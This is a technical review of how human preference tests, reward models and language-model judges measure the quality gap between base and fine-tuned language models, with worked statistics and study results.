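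The measured win rates were 79% and 78%. In log-odds, each measured lead is about two-thirds as large as the predicted one. InstructGPT's lead over T0 is 351 Elo points when calculated from each model's results against the SFT model, and 230 when measured directly.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference. Allowing for the published margins, the predictions could be as low as 87% for T0 and 85% for FLAN, while the direct measurements could be as high as 83% and 82%. Ouyang and colleagues picked the FLAN and T0 versions with the highest reward-model scores, but this matters little if the same versions were used in both comparisons.

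Careless voting at a constant rate can't fully explain this shortfall. Random votes do reduce a large lead by more than a small one, but about 40% of all votes would have to be random to bring the T0 prediction down to 79%. No model could then win more than 80% of comparisons, and InstructGPT beat GPT-3 85% of the time. The rate might have varied, though, if raters were more careful when one of the answers came from GPT-3.

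If each tie counts as half a win, ties have the same effect as random votes. But if raters declared ties more often when models were similar in quality, ties would have been more common in comparisons with the SFT model than between InstructGPT and T0. That would make the direct win rate higher than predicted, not lower.

Differences between prompts fit the numbers better. Suppose that on 40% of prompts, raters split evenly between any two of the three fine-tuned models, perhaps because all of them answer adequately. On the other 60%, InstructGPT beats the SFT model 89% of the time, and the SFT model beats T0 89% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model can hold exactly on every prompt, in which case InstructGPT beats T0 98.5% of the time on the harder ones. The averages over all prompts are then:

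- InstructGPT against the SFT model: 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 89% = 73.4%
- InstructGPT against T0: 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 98.5% = 79.1%

These are very close to the real results. GPT-3 could still lose 85% of comparisons with InstructGPT, because it may fail even on prompts that all the fine-tuned models handle well. The numbers in this example are invented to match the real ones, so they show only that the explanation is possible.

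Raters may also have judged different pairs by different criteria. For instance, they might have chosen between InstructGPT and the SFT model by how well each answer was written, but between InstructGPT and T0 by whether the answer was detailed enough. A single score per model can't represent both criteria. The published averages are not enough to separate this effect from that of mixing prompts. In either case, a gap calculated through a third model can be much larger than the gap raters report when they compare the two models directly.

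### Anthropic's tests of prompted models

Anthropic's first large human test, reported in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), compared base models of five sizes, from 200 million to 52 billion parameters, in live chats. Each model began with a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. The test did not include base models without a prompt. The researchers thought that a model without any example would be very unlikely to keep to a dialogue format or signal the end of its turn.

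Contractors chose the more helpful and honest reply in about 6,000 comparisons. Elo scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size up to 13 billion parameters. The 13B model beat the 200M model 87% of the time, about the same lead that InstructGPT had over GPT-3. Improvement almost stopped beyond that size. The 52B model beat the 13B model only 55% of the time, and it beat the 200M model 84% of the time, slightly less often than the 13B model did.

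Askell and colleagues didn't believe that the two largest models were equally capable. They blamed the test, because their contractors had only simple instructions and an incentive to finish quickly. This is plausible, but the number of comparisons was also a limitation. There were 14 pairings, so an even split would have given each about 430 comparisons and a margin of error of nearly 5 points. The team collected somewhat more for the larger models, but the three to five comparisons from each conversation weren't independent. Even with careful raters, a small advantage for the 52B model would have been hard to establish.

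These results fit the Bradley-Terry model better than the InstructGPT results do. The table below shows the win rate predicted for each pair of models from their results against a third model.

| Study | Pair | Linked through | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | InstructGPT against T0 | SFT model | 88% | 79% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | InstructGPT against FLAN | SFT model | 87% | 78% |
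| Askell and colleagues | 13B against 200M | 3B | 82% | 87% |
| Askell and colleagues | 52B against 200M | 3B | 82% | 84% |
| Askell and colleagues | 13B against 800M | 3B | 74% | 74% |
| Askell and colleagues | 52B against 800M | 3B | 74% | 75% |

In Askell and colleagues' study, the models differed only in size and shared the same prompt, so they probably failed in similar ways but to different degrees. One score per model may be enough then. In the InstructGPT study, the models had learned from different kinds of examples, and their relative quality could vary more from one prompt to the next. These are only two studies, with different raters and tasks, but they suggest that Elo scores are less reliable for comparing training methods than for comparing model sizes.

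Askell and colleagues also compared the prompted models with context-distilled ones, which were trained to give the same next-token probabilities without the prompt as they would with it. At both 13B and 52B, contractors preferred the prompted base model about 54% of the time, even though the distilled model had undergone further training. That training only imitated a prompt, so the result has little bearing on what SFT or RLHF can achieve.

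### RLHF against a distilled baseline

Anthropic's next study used the distilled 52B model as its baseline. Bai and colleagues report how often crowdworkers preferred an RLHF model to this baseline, which already behaves like an assistant. Their Elo scores therefore leave out most of the disadvantage GPT-3 had from continuing requests instead of answering them. The scores are more comparable to InstructGPT's 71% win rate against few-shot GPT-3 than to its 85% against plain GPT-3.

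Crowdworkers still found the RLHF models clearly more helpful than the distilled ones. The gap in Elo points was roughly the same at each model size. RLHF evidently taught the models more than how to keep to a chat format, because the distilled models could already do that.

The sampling method may have made the lead larger. The earlier study had excluded the least likely tokens, which made up the last 5% of probability. Bai and colleagues found that raters liked the RLHF models better without this restriction, so they removed it for every model, including the distilled baseline, although the change may not have suited the baseline.

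The size of the lead also depended on how recent the training data was. Bai and colleagues updated their models about once a week, using each new RLHF model to collect the next set of comparisons. Crowdworkers preferred the updated models to those trained on the original data. Because the updated models had also trained on about 20% more data with better settings, the researchers ran a controlled test. They trained one model on about 44,000 comparisons from the original distilled model, and another on the same number split evenly among that model, the best-of-several answers and the weekly models. Crowdworkers preferred the second model, which seems to have learned something from comparisons of better answers that it couldn't have learned from ordinary ones.

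Anthropic also hired professional writers to write high-quality assistant replies, and crowdworkers preferred the replies of the best of these models about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues warn against reading this as a measure of performance on real work. The crowdworkers weren't expected to check facts closely, and they often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work.

### Elo curves that start from a base model

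In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic included base models in the human tests of a method that trains a model partly on an AI's judgements of its answers. They started RLHF training directly from 52B base models, without first distilling a prompt into them, because they had found that distillation helped little compared with RLHF. Crowdworkers then chatted with versions of the models saved at different points in training, so the helpfulness curve for RLHF begins at the base model.

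The other curves begin at SL-CAI, a base model with one round of supervised fine-tuning. To train it, the researchers had an earlier RLHF model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, and also answer ordinary requests so that SL-CAI would stay helpful. Crowdworkers rated SL-CAI as more helpful than the base model, but less helpful than either of the final RLHF models, one trained for helpfulness alone and the other for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues found the same order for base, SFT and RLHF models.

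The curves are less useful for measuring the size of the gap. The researchers set SL-CAI's score to zero, so the base model's negative score means only that it was less helpful than SL-CAI. They collected 10,274 helpfulness comparisons across 24 saved versions. Each comparison involves two versions, so each version appears in about 860 comparisons on average. The score difference between the base model and a late RLHF version may depend partly on comparisons with the versions in between. The InstructGPT results show how inaccurate such indirect estimates can be when the models are of different kinds.

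### A poetry test that the base model sometimes won

The tests so far mostly asked which answer was more helpful, and the base model lost. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked about other qualities. They had three 70B models write four-line poems on everyday topics: the base model Llama 3.1 and two fine-tuned versions of it, Meta's Llama-Instruct and an independent team's Tulu 3. Crowdworkers then compared pairs of poems, judging which was more original, which was more pleasant and which they preferred in separate tasks, so that a question about one quality wouldn't influence the answers about another.

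For each of four topics and three questions, West and Potts ran a contest between 15 poems, five from each model. They collected 60 votes per contest, used a variant of the Bradley-Terry model to rank the poems, and recorded which model had written the winner.

| Question | Base model | Llama-Instruct | Tulu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More original | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| More pleasant | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Preferred | 1 | 1 | 2 |

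In one contest between poems about coffee, the base model wrote about adenosine, receptors and synapses, while the fine-tuned models wrote about rich aromas and the start of the day. Raters' preferences correlated more with pleasantness than with originality, with average rank correlations across the poems of 0.34 and −0.08. Training models on choices like these would reward pleasant poems more than original ones.

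The study is very small, with 720 votes in total, of which only 240 concern preference. Each poem appeared in an average of eight comparisons per contest, and most of the 105 possible pairs in each contest received no vote. If pairs were chosen evenly at random, only about 114 of the preference votes compared a base poem with a fine-tuned one.

The base model is still unlikely to have won all four originality contests by luck. If the three models were equally original, it would do this once in 81 tries. The preference result is much weaker evidence, because if the models were equally popular, the base model would win at most one contest about 59% of the time. The median preference ranks are a better indication that raters generally liked its poems less, even though one of them came first. Its median was the worst of the three, at 10.5 out of 15, compared with a midpoint of 8.

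The contest rules also helped the base model. Only the best poem in each set of 15 counts, so a model with very uneven output can win even if its typical poem is poor. West and Potts also sampled each model until they had 20 poems of the right length, then took the five at random from those, so raters never saw an output that wasn't a four-line poem. In the InstructGPT study, such an output would have lost, and failures of this kind were probably one of the most common reasons GPT-3 lost.

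These choices suit a writer who is willing to generate many drafts and keep one. The base model may be more useful to that writer, even though most raters would choose the other model's typical poem. The results don't conflict with InstructGPT's 85% win rate, which was measured on single answers to customers' varied requests.

### Human tests from 2025 and 2026

Tests in which people compare a recent base model with its fine-tuned version are still rare. Besides West and Potts's study, one small example is *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), which used human ratings mainly to check an automated judge's verdicts. It includes 20 pairs of texts, with one text from a base model and the other from its fine-tuned version. The pairs cover five models and five kinds of writing, so some combinations have no pair.

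The only evaluator, one of the paper's authors, graded each text from 1 to 5 for fluency and for relevance without knowing which model had written it. The researchers treated the higher grade as a preference. With 20 pairs, even an 85% win rate would have a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 95%. A sample this small can reveal that an automated judge is badly wrong, but it can't measure the gap between models precisely.

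Other projects exclude base models from the human tests. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), which had people compare models that answer in Basque, tested its base models only on benchmarks because they couldn't follow instructions. Askell and colleagues gave much the same reason in 2021, and it assumes that the base model would have had no helpful prompt.

*RSI Arena* (2026) had ten AI agents each fine-tune the same base model, and people compared the results with NVIDIA's own fine-tuned version. After an adjustment for style, the best agent's model scored 1,095 and NVIDIA's scored 1,094, which shows that an AI agent matched NVIDIA's fine-tuning in human votes. Because people compared only fine-tuned models, how much either model improved on the base model is known only from benchmarks, which set the base model's score at zero.

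*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) tests a system that switches between a base model and a fine-tuned one while writing a single answer. The system aims to increase variety without losing quality. Four annotators compared it with the fine-tuned model alone. Their votes can show whether adding the base model helps, but not how the base model would perform by itself.

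A model described as "base" can also be one that has already been fine-tuned. For *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three people compared 150 pairs of answers from a "base policy" and a version of it trained further with reinforcement learning. The base policy was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which its developers had already fine-tuned to answer questions with written reasoning. A win rate from such a test measures only the effect of the last stage of training, so it could be close to 50% even if fine-tuning as a whole had made a large difference.

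The best human measurements of the gap therefore cover models from 2021 and 2022. Both base models and fine-tuning have improved since then, so the gap could have grown or shrunk. Repeating the InstructGPT comparison with a current model would take only a few hundred votes against the plain base model and a few hundred more against a well-prompted one.

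## Reward models trained on human choices

Collecting human votes on every new model is slow and expensive, so developers often use a reward model to predict them. They mainly use reward models to train language models, but they can also use them to compare a fine-tuned model with its base model on thousands of prompts without collecting new votes.

### How developers build one

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts. Most of the answers came from SFT models and some from RLHF models. To build a reward model, the researchers took an SFT model and replaced its final layer, which produces a score for every possible next token, with one that produces a single number. They used reward models with only 6 billion parameters, even for training the 175B language model, because this saved a lot of compute and larger ones could be unstable to train.

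A fine-tuned model seems to be a better starting point for a reward model than a base model. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the same comparisons. The one built from the base model scored 64.9 on their benchmark, and the one built from Meta's fine-tuned version scored 72.8.

The training rule comes from applying the Bradley-Terry model to single answers instead of whole language models. If r(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x, the probability that raters choose answer A over answer B is σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

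Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, it minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability given to the choice that the rater made:

loss = −ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Suppose answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a rater chooses A is 69%. If the rater chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the rater chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. Training pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down. The push is proportional to the probability that the reward model assigned to the rejected answer, so it is more than twice as strong when the rater chooses B.

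During training, each vote for response A raises its score relative to response B, and each vote for B lowers it. If 70% of raters choose A, these adjustments balance when A's score is higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The score difference can therefore reflect how divided raters are, even though each vote records only a choice.

### Keeping each ranking together

When Ouyang and colleagues treated the pairs from a ranking as separate examples, their reward model overfit. Each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight of the 36 pairs, so the model trained on it up to eight separate times in one pass through the data. It could then memorize particular answers instead of learning what raters liked about them.

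Ouyang and colleagues solved the problem by putting all the pairs from one ranking into the same batch, so that they contribute to a single update. The network also needs to process each answer only once, because nine scores are enough to calculate all 36 differences. They averaged the loss over the pairs in each ranking. Otherwise, a ranking of nine answers would count six times as much as a ranking of four, which yields only six pairs.

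Most developers still train reward models for just one pass through the data to avoid overfitting, but this may be too cautious. Malik and colleagues trained eight of their eighteen best reward models for two passes.

### The arbitrary zero

Reward model scores have no natural zero because the training loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues set the average score of the raters' own answers to 0, but this doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. The loss would stay the same if every answer about cooking gained 3 points and every answer about law lost 2. Two models' average scores can therefore be compared only if both models answer the same prompts, so that these offsets cancel.

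### Learning from ratings instead of choices

Some reward models learn to predict grades. Raters for the HelpSteer2 dataset graded each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang and colleagues trained regression models on these grades by minimizing squared error, so predicting 2.4 for an answer graded 3 gives a loss of 0.36. ArmoRM, a widely used reward model described in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), predicts 19 attributes.

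A regression score can be interpreted on its own. On the HelpSteer2 scale, 4 means perfectly helpful and 0 means not helpful. Scores from Wang and colleagues' best Bradley-Terry model, which ranged from −33.5 to 2.65 on one benchmark, can be interpreted only by comparing them with scores for other answers to the same prompt.

Raters had both graded and compared the HelpSteer2 answers, so Wang and colleagues could compare training on grades with training on choices using the same material. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, a model trained by regression on helpfulness grades alone scored 93.0. A model trained on choices with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss scored 91.5, and one trained with a version that gave more weight to strong preferences scored 92.7. Starting the weighted Bradley-Terry training from the regression model raised the score to 93.7, so grades and choices probably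 contain somewhat different information.

Regression training and giving strong preferences more weight both make it harder to turn scores into win rates. With regression training, a one-point lead need not correspond to any particular share of votes. Weighting strong preferences distorts the predicted probabilities. Suppose that for a certain kind of pair, 60% of votes slightly favor A and 40% strongly favor B. If strong preferences count three times as much, the odds for A become 0.6 to 1.2, and its predicted win rate falls from 60% to 33%.

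### From scores to a predicted win rate

When a reward model is trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, the difference between two answers' scores is the predicted log-odds that a person prefers the first answer to the second. Bai and colleagues therefore treat scores, Elo points and win rates as interchangeable. If a fine-tuned model's answers score 1.7 points higher than the base model's on every prompt, the predicted win rate is σ(1.7), or about 85%.

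In practice, the lead varies from prompt to prompt, and the order of the calculation matters. One can average the leads and convert the result, or convert each lead and average the probabilities:

- Averaging scores first: σ(average lead)
- Averaging probabilities: average of σ(lead)

Only the average of the win probabilities on individual prompts predicts the share of votes, and it can differ widely from the win rate calculated from the average lead. If the fine-tuned model leads by 6 points on the 30% of prompts where the base model fails completely, and trails by 1 point on the other 70%, its average lead is 1.1 points, which converts to a win rate of 75%. But its predicted win rate is 99.8% on the first group of prompts and 26.9% on the second, for an average of 49%, so raters would choose the base model slightly more often despite its lower average score.

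The two results differ because a win rate can't exceed 100%. Increasing a lead from 3 points to 6 raises the predicted win rate only from 95% to nearly 100%, but it doubles that prompt's contribution to the average score. Comparisons with a base model are especially likely to include large leads, because a base model may answer some prompts well and not attempt others. If the fine-tuned model leads on every prompt, averaging the scores before converting them to a win rate will either overstate the win rate or leave it unchanged.

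The same problem arises within a single prompt when each model gives several answers, so testers should convert the score difference for each pair of answers before averaging.

### Accuracy and calibration

Developers usually first test a reward model on comparisons left out of its training. Its accuracy is the share of these comparisons in which it gave the higher score to the answer the rater chose. To test whether their reward models had learned only the tastes of particular raters, Ouyang and colleagues divided the raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. Accuracy was 72.4% for raters whose choices were in the training data and 69.6% for those in the held-out group.

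The small drop suggests that the reward models had mostly learned preferences that the raters shared. Two of the raters agreed 72.6% of the time, so the reward models predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater would have. Higher accuracy should be possible, because agreement between raters isn't an upper limit on how well a program can predict their choices.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee a correct measurement of the gap. Suppose raters prefer the fine-tuned model in 85 of 100 comparisons. A reward model that always favoured the fine-tuned model would be 85% accurate but give a win rate of 100%. One that made 12 mistakes in each direction would be only 76% accurate but give the correct win rate of 85%.

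Calibration is more relevant because it tests the predicted probabilities. Bai and colleagues grouped pairs by score difference and compared the share of correct predictions in each group with the share the formula predicts. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident, meaning raters agreed with them a little more often than the scores implied. An underconfident reward model would tend to understate a large win rate.

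These results apply to the kinds of pairs in the test. A reward model can be well calibrated overall and still be wrong about base models if their answers make up little or none of the data. Testers could correct for this by collecting some human votes on the pairs they care about and fitting a multiplier a in

P = σ(a × score difference)

A lead of 2 points normally implies an 88% win rate. If the scaling factor a, estimated from the votes, is 0.5, the same lead implies only 73%.

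### What benchmarks measure

The original RewardBench benchmark (2024) compares reward models from different developers using 2,985 pairs of answers, each with one labelled as better. By October 2024, the best reward models scored around 94%, but some of this may have come from imitating GPT-4. Wang and colleagues compared their best model with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a leading rival trained partly on GPT-4's judgements. On the benchmark's hardest chat questions, the rival was ahead by at most 2.2 points where people had supplied the labels, and by 10.8 to 19.2 points where GPT-4 had.

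RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues released in June 2025, is harder. For most of its 1,865 prompts, a reward model must give the highest score to the one good answer out of four, so guessing yields 25%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the best average score in their paper, 84.1. It got 98.4% at spotting answers that stayed on topic, but only 66.3% at spotting answers that followed precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

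Malik and colleagues tested correctness instead of preference because preferences are subjective. A high score therefore shows that a reward model can recognise certain faults, but it is weaker evidence that the model can predict which of two acceptable answers people would choose.

### Testing reward models against human votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. It is based partly on 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from unnamed models. The most accurate reward model they tested, Athene-RM-70B, agreed with 66.6% of the votes, excluding ties.

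Its ranking of the 20 language models was much closer to the voters' ranking, with a correlation of 0.93. Mistakes on single votes can partly cancel when a reward model scores hundreds of answers from each language model. For measuring the gap between two models, this correlation is more encouraging than the 66.6% figure. But Frick and colleagues chose 20 popular, high-performing models and favoured ones already trained with RLHF, so the result doesn't cover base models.

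The researchers also tested how well each reward model worked for training. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine reward models each chose a preferred and a rejected answer for every prompt, and they used each set of choices to train a separate copy of Llama with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes comparing these nine copies and three unmodified Llama models.

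The copy trained with Athene-RM-70B did best, scoring 1,216 Elo points against the original's 1,178, which corresponds to a win rate of about 55%. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original, but by less than the margin of error. One of these four was trained with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, even though that reward model scored 93.8 on RewardBench. Among the nine reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce language models that people liked less.

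A reward model's accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of how much people liked the models trained with it, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues gave more weight to the prompt categories where a reward model was weakest. A reward model's ability to rank the 20 language models had almost no correlation with how much people liked the trained models. DPO training depends on choosing between similar answers from one model, which is evidently a different skill from ranking models.

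The evidence for accuracy is still limited. With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many possible predictors, so the best one's correlation is probably overstated. They trained only one language model, using one method. Some of them had helped build the Athene reward models, which took the top two places, although voters didn't know which model they were judging.

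Malik and colleagues' results also indicate that fresh human votes are a better test than a correctness benchmark of whether a reward model predicts human preference. They tested 17 of their own reward models on both RewardBench 2 and Frick and colleagues' human votes. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.89, but in the published scores this falls to about 0.46 without three models that the researchers had deliberately made bad by training them on reversed choices. One reward model scored 55.5 on RewardBench 2 and agreed with 62.5% of the human votes, while another scored 72.6 and agreed with 63.2%.

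RewardBench 2 is more useful for choosing a reward model to pick the best of several answers than for choosing one to use in reinforcement learning. Across 113 reward models, its scores correlated at 0.87 with results when each model picked one of 16 answers, mostly to questions with checkable solutions. It predicted reinforcement learning results poorly. Reward models scoring from about 50 to 69 produced almost equally good language models, while some with higher scores did worse because the researchers had built them from a different model than the one they were training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also found that the most accurate reward model need not be the best one to train against.

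### Reward models in 2026

Many recent reward models write a comparison of the answers before judging them. *RRC* (2026) trained both this kind and the older kind, which outputs a number, on HelpSteer3, a set of 40,500 human preferences with written explanations. Training on such explanations doesn't necessarily help. In 2024, Wang and colleagues found that a model trained on the full explanations scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for one trained on the choices alone.

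Researchers still use the older benchmarks. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (November 2026) reports results on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can judge an answer by its content rather than its polished style. Individual tastes remain hard to predict. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), even the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was less than 76% accurate in every subject area.

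Many public reward models also learn from AI judgements. InternLM2-7B-Reward's developers trained it on more than 2.4 million pairs from both human and AI sources, and INF-ORM's developers had GPT-4o rate how much better each preferred answer was. Scores from such models partly predict what another AI would choose, so they are less independent of AI judges than they may appear.

### Scoring text from a base model

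A reward model learns from the answers that raters compared, and these rarely come from a base model. Ouyang and colleagues mostly used answers from SFT models, and Bai and colleagues used answers from models that already behaved like assistants. The models listed as sources for RewardBench 2 are all fine-tuned, so a high score on that benchmark doesn't show that a reward model can judge base-model text well.

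Wang and colleagues' reward models calculate their score from the network's state at the marker that ends an answer. This is a problem when a base model keeps writing until the tester cuts it off, perhaps after answering the question and starting on an unrelated one. The tester must then add the marker to unfinished text, which is unlike most of the reward model's training data.

Reward models can badly misjudge unfamiliar text. Bai and colleagues tested theirs on a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The models were 86% accurate but made a few confident mistakes. In the worst one, a person asks how US presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests using Google. In the other, it claims to have searched the web, then gives a detailed explanation that wrongly puts the number of electors at 270 and the votes needed to win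 at 250, instead of 538 and 270. The reward models scored the second reply much higher.

Bai and colleagues suggest this happened because people had written both replies, while the training data contained only text written by models. A base model imitates text written by people, so reward models could misjudge its output in a similar way. But the reward models may have predicted the crowdworkers' choice correctly, because crowdworkers who didn't check the facts might also have chosen the detailed reply.

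A reward model may also favour text from the model it was built on. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Each family of reward models ranked answers from its own family of language models slightly higher than other reward models did. Developers often build a reward model from a version of the model they are fine-tuning, so this bias could make the fine-tuned model look better.

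These biases probably matter less when the base model fails completely. The best reward models detect off-topic answers very well, and a base model's worst outputs are often off topic. Errors in the size of a large lead also have little effect on the win rate. If the true lead is 4 points and the reward model gives 6, the predicted win rate rises only from 98.2% to 99.8%, but the Elo gap rises from about 695 points to 1,042. Errors are more likely to affect the win rate when the base model gives a reasonable answer in an unusual style.

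There is little direct evidence on how large the errors are. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a small reward model on Reddit posts and summaries they had translated from English into French, Spanish and German. They also measured the model's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

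| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar answers hurt the reward model's performance more than unfamiliar prompts did. Translating the summaries removed about 30% of the model's advantage over guessing and made it more overconfident. Some of the loss may have come from the translations themselves, because a clumsy translation could make the better summary worse.

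LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. The reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence when the changes were moderate, but extreme changes lowered confidence enough to match accuracy again. If base-model text has a similar effect, a reward model might be most misleading on answers that look almost normal. However, translated and scrambled summaries are only rough substitutes for base-model text.

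Reward models can also be less accurate on answers from another fine-tuned model. A model trained with DPO can score an answer by comparing the probability it gives that answer with the probability its starting model gives. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that the accuracy of such scorers fell by up to 7% on answers from a different model, a larger drop than for ordinary reward models.

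*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) includes a base model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and reports the accuracy of several reward models used to train it. However, it measures that accuracy against ArmoRM's scores. A reward model trained on similar data could agree with ArmoRM even when both misjudge a base model's answers, so this accuracy can't show how well either one predicts human choices.

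## Language models as judges

Since 2023, researchers have often used general language models as judges because they need only a prompt to compare two answers, whereas a reward model must first be trained on thousands of human choices.

### How a judge works

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested the main designs in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). In a pairwise design, the prompt contains the request, both answers and an instruction to say which is better or declare a tie. A judge can also grade each answer on its own, from 1 to 10. Grading takes fewer judgments when there are many models, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. But a judge's grades, like people's, may not reflect small differences, and they probably shift more than comparisons when testers switch to another judge.

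Testers can also record a verdict as a probability, by asking the judge for a one-letter answer and reading the probabilities it assigns to "A" and "B" as the next token. If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the judge's preference for A is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. Averaging these preferences can give a very different win rate from counting verdicts. If a judge's preference for model A is 60% on every prompt, A's win rate is 60% by averaging and 100% by counting.

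Because the order of the answers can affect the verdict, careful testers run each comparison twice, swapping the answers the second time. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the same answer won both times, and otherwise recorded a tie. Randomizing the order requires half as many judgments and works well enough in a large test.

A judge needs a reference answer for some questions. GPT-4 often accepted wrong answers to mathematics problems that it could solve on its own. On ten such questions, each judged in both answer orders, it failed 14 times out of 20. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced the failures to 6, but it often repeated mistakes from the answers it was grading. When it solved each problem separately and then graded with that solution in the prompt, it failed 3 times.

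A rubric lists what the judge should consider. The rubric in Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026) has five criteria: accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. Combining it with step-by-step reasoning and swapping the order of the answers raised agreement with human votes by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were too small to distinguish from chance. Longer prompts aren't always better. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025), Liu, Liu and Cohan had the judge name only the better answer, without an explanation, because that prompt had done better in earlier tests than the prompts of two popular benchmarks.

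### AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard

Those two benchmarks are AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval grew out of *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a set of tools for trying out training methods with simulated raters. *AlpacaFarm* combined 805 instructions from five public test sets, and models' win rates on them closely matched their win rates on real requests to a public demo.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the later benchmark. The model under test and a fixed opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer all 805 instructions. A judge, also running on GPT-4 Turbo, receives each pair of answers in random order and outputs a preference probability. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and a newer version adjusts it for length.

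MT-Bench scores a model's answers without comparing them to another model's. It consists of 80 questions in eight categories, each with a follow-up. In one, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 grades the answer to each turn from 1 to 10, and the model's score is the average of its 160 grades.

Arena-Hard has 500 difficult, mostly technical requests, which its developers selected automatically from crowdsourced data. The judge compares a model's answers with those of an early version of GPT-4.

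These benchmarks are now of little use for measuring the strongest models. GPT-4 scored 8.99 out of 10 on MT-Bench in 2023, which left little room for higher scores even then. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both compare models against 2023 versions of GPT-4. In Liu and colleagues' 2025 results, Gemini 2.0 Flash already had win rates of 72% on AlpacaEval and 83% on Arena-Hard, before adjustment for length or style. The best models of late 2026 are much stronger and probably lose too rarely for the original versions of these benchmarks to rank them well.

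AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard can still separate small open models. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, won 24% of comparisons on AlpacaEval and 29% on Arena-Hard. Testers can also keep the benchmarks' instructions but replace the opponent and the judge. The base model is the obvious opponent for measuring the effect of fine-tuning.

### Agreement with people

Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with individual human votes. The early studies also measured how often people agreed with each other:

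| Test | Judge and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, ties left out | 85% | 81% |
| MT-Bench, ties included | 66% | 63% |
| AlpacaFarm, no tie option | 65% | 66% |

For MT-Bench, 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six models. GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, which became the best-known evidence for using language models as judges. However, that figure leaves out ties, which removed more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4's judgments and people's. Agreement was about 70% for closely matched models and almost 100% for the most unequal ones, so a judge is more reliable for comparing a fine-tuned model with a weak base model than for comparing two good fine-tuned models.

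A judge can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other, just by consistently picking the more popular answer. AlpacaFarm compared a pool of 13 simulated raters, all prompted OpenAI models, with the majority vote of three crowdworkers. The pool matched the majority about as often as another crowdworker did. The best single GPT-4 prompt matched it slightly more often, 68% of the time.

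Much stronger judges have raised these figures only slightly. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, Xu and Sun (2026) had GPT-5.2 judge 39,716 comparisons in which Chatbot Arena visitors had voted for one answer. It agreed with 68% of the votes, hardly more than the 66.6% that Frick and colleagues' best reward model achieved in 2024 on a different sample.

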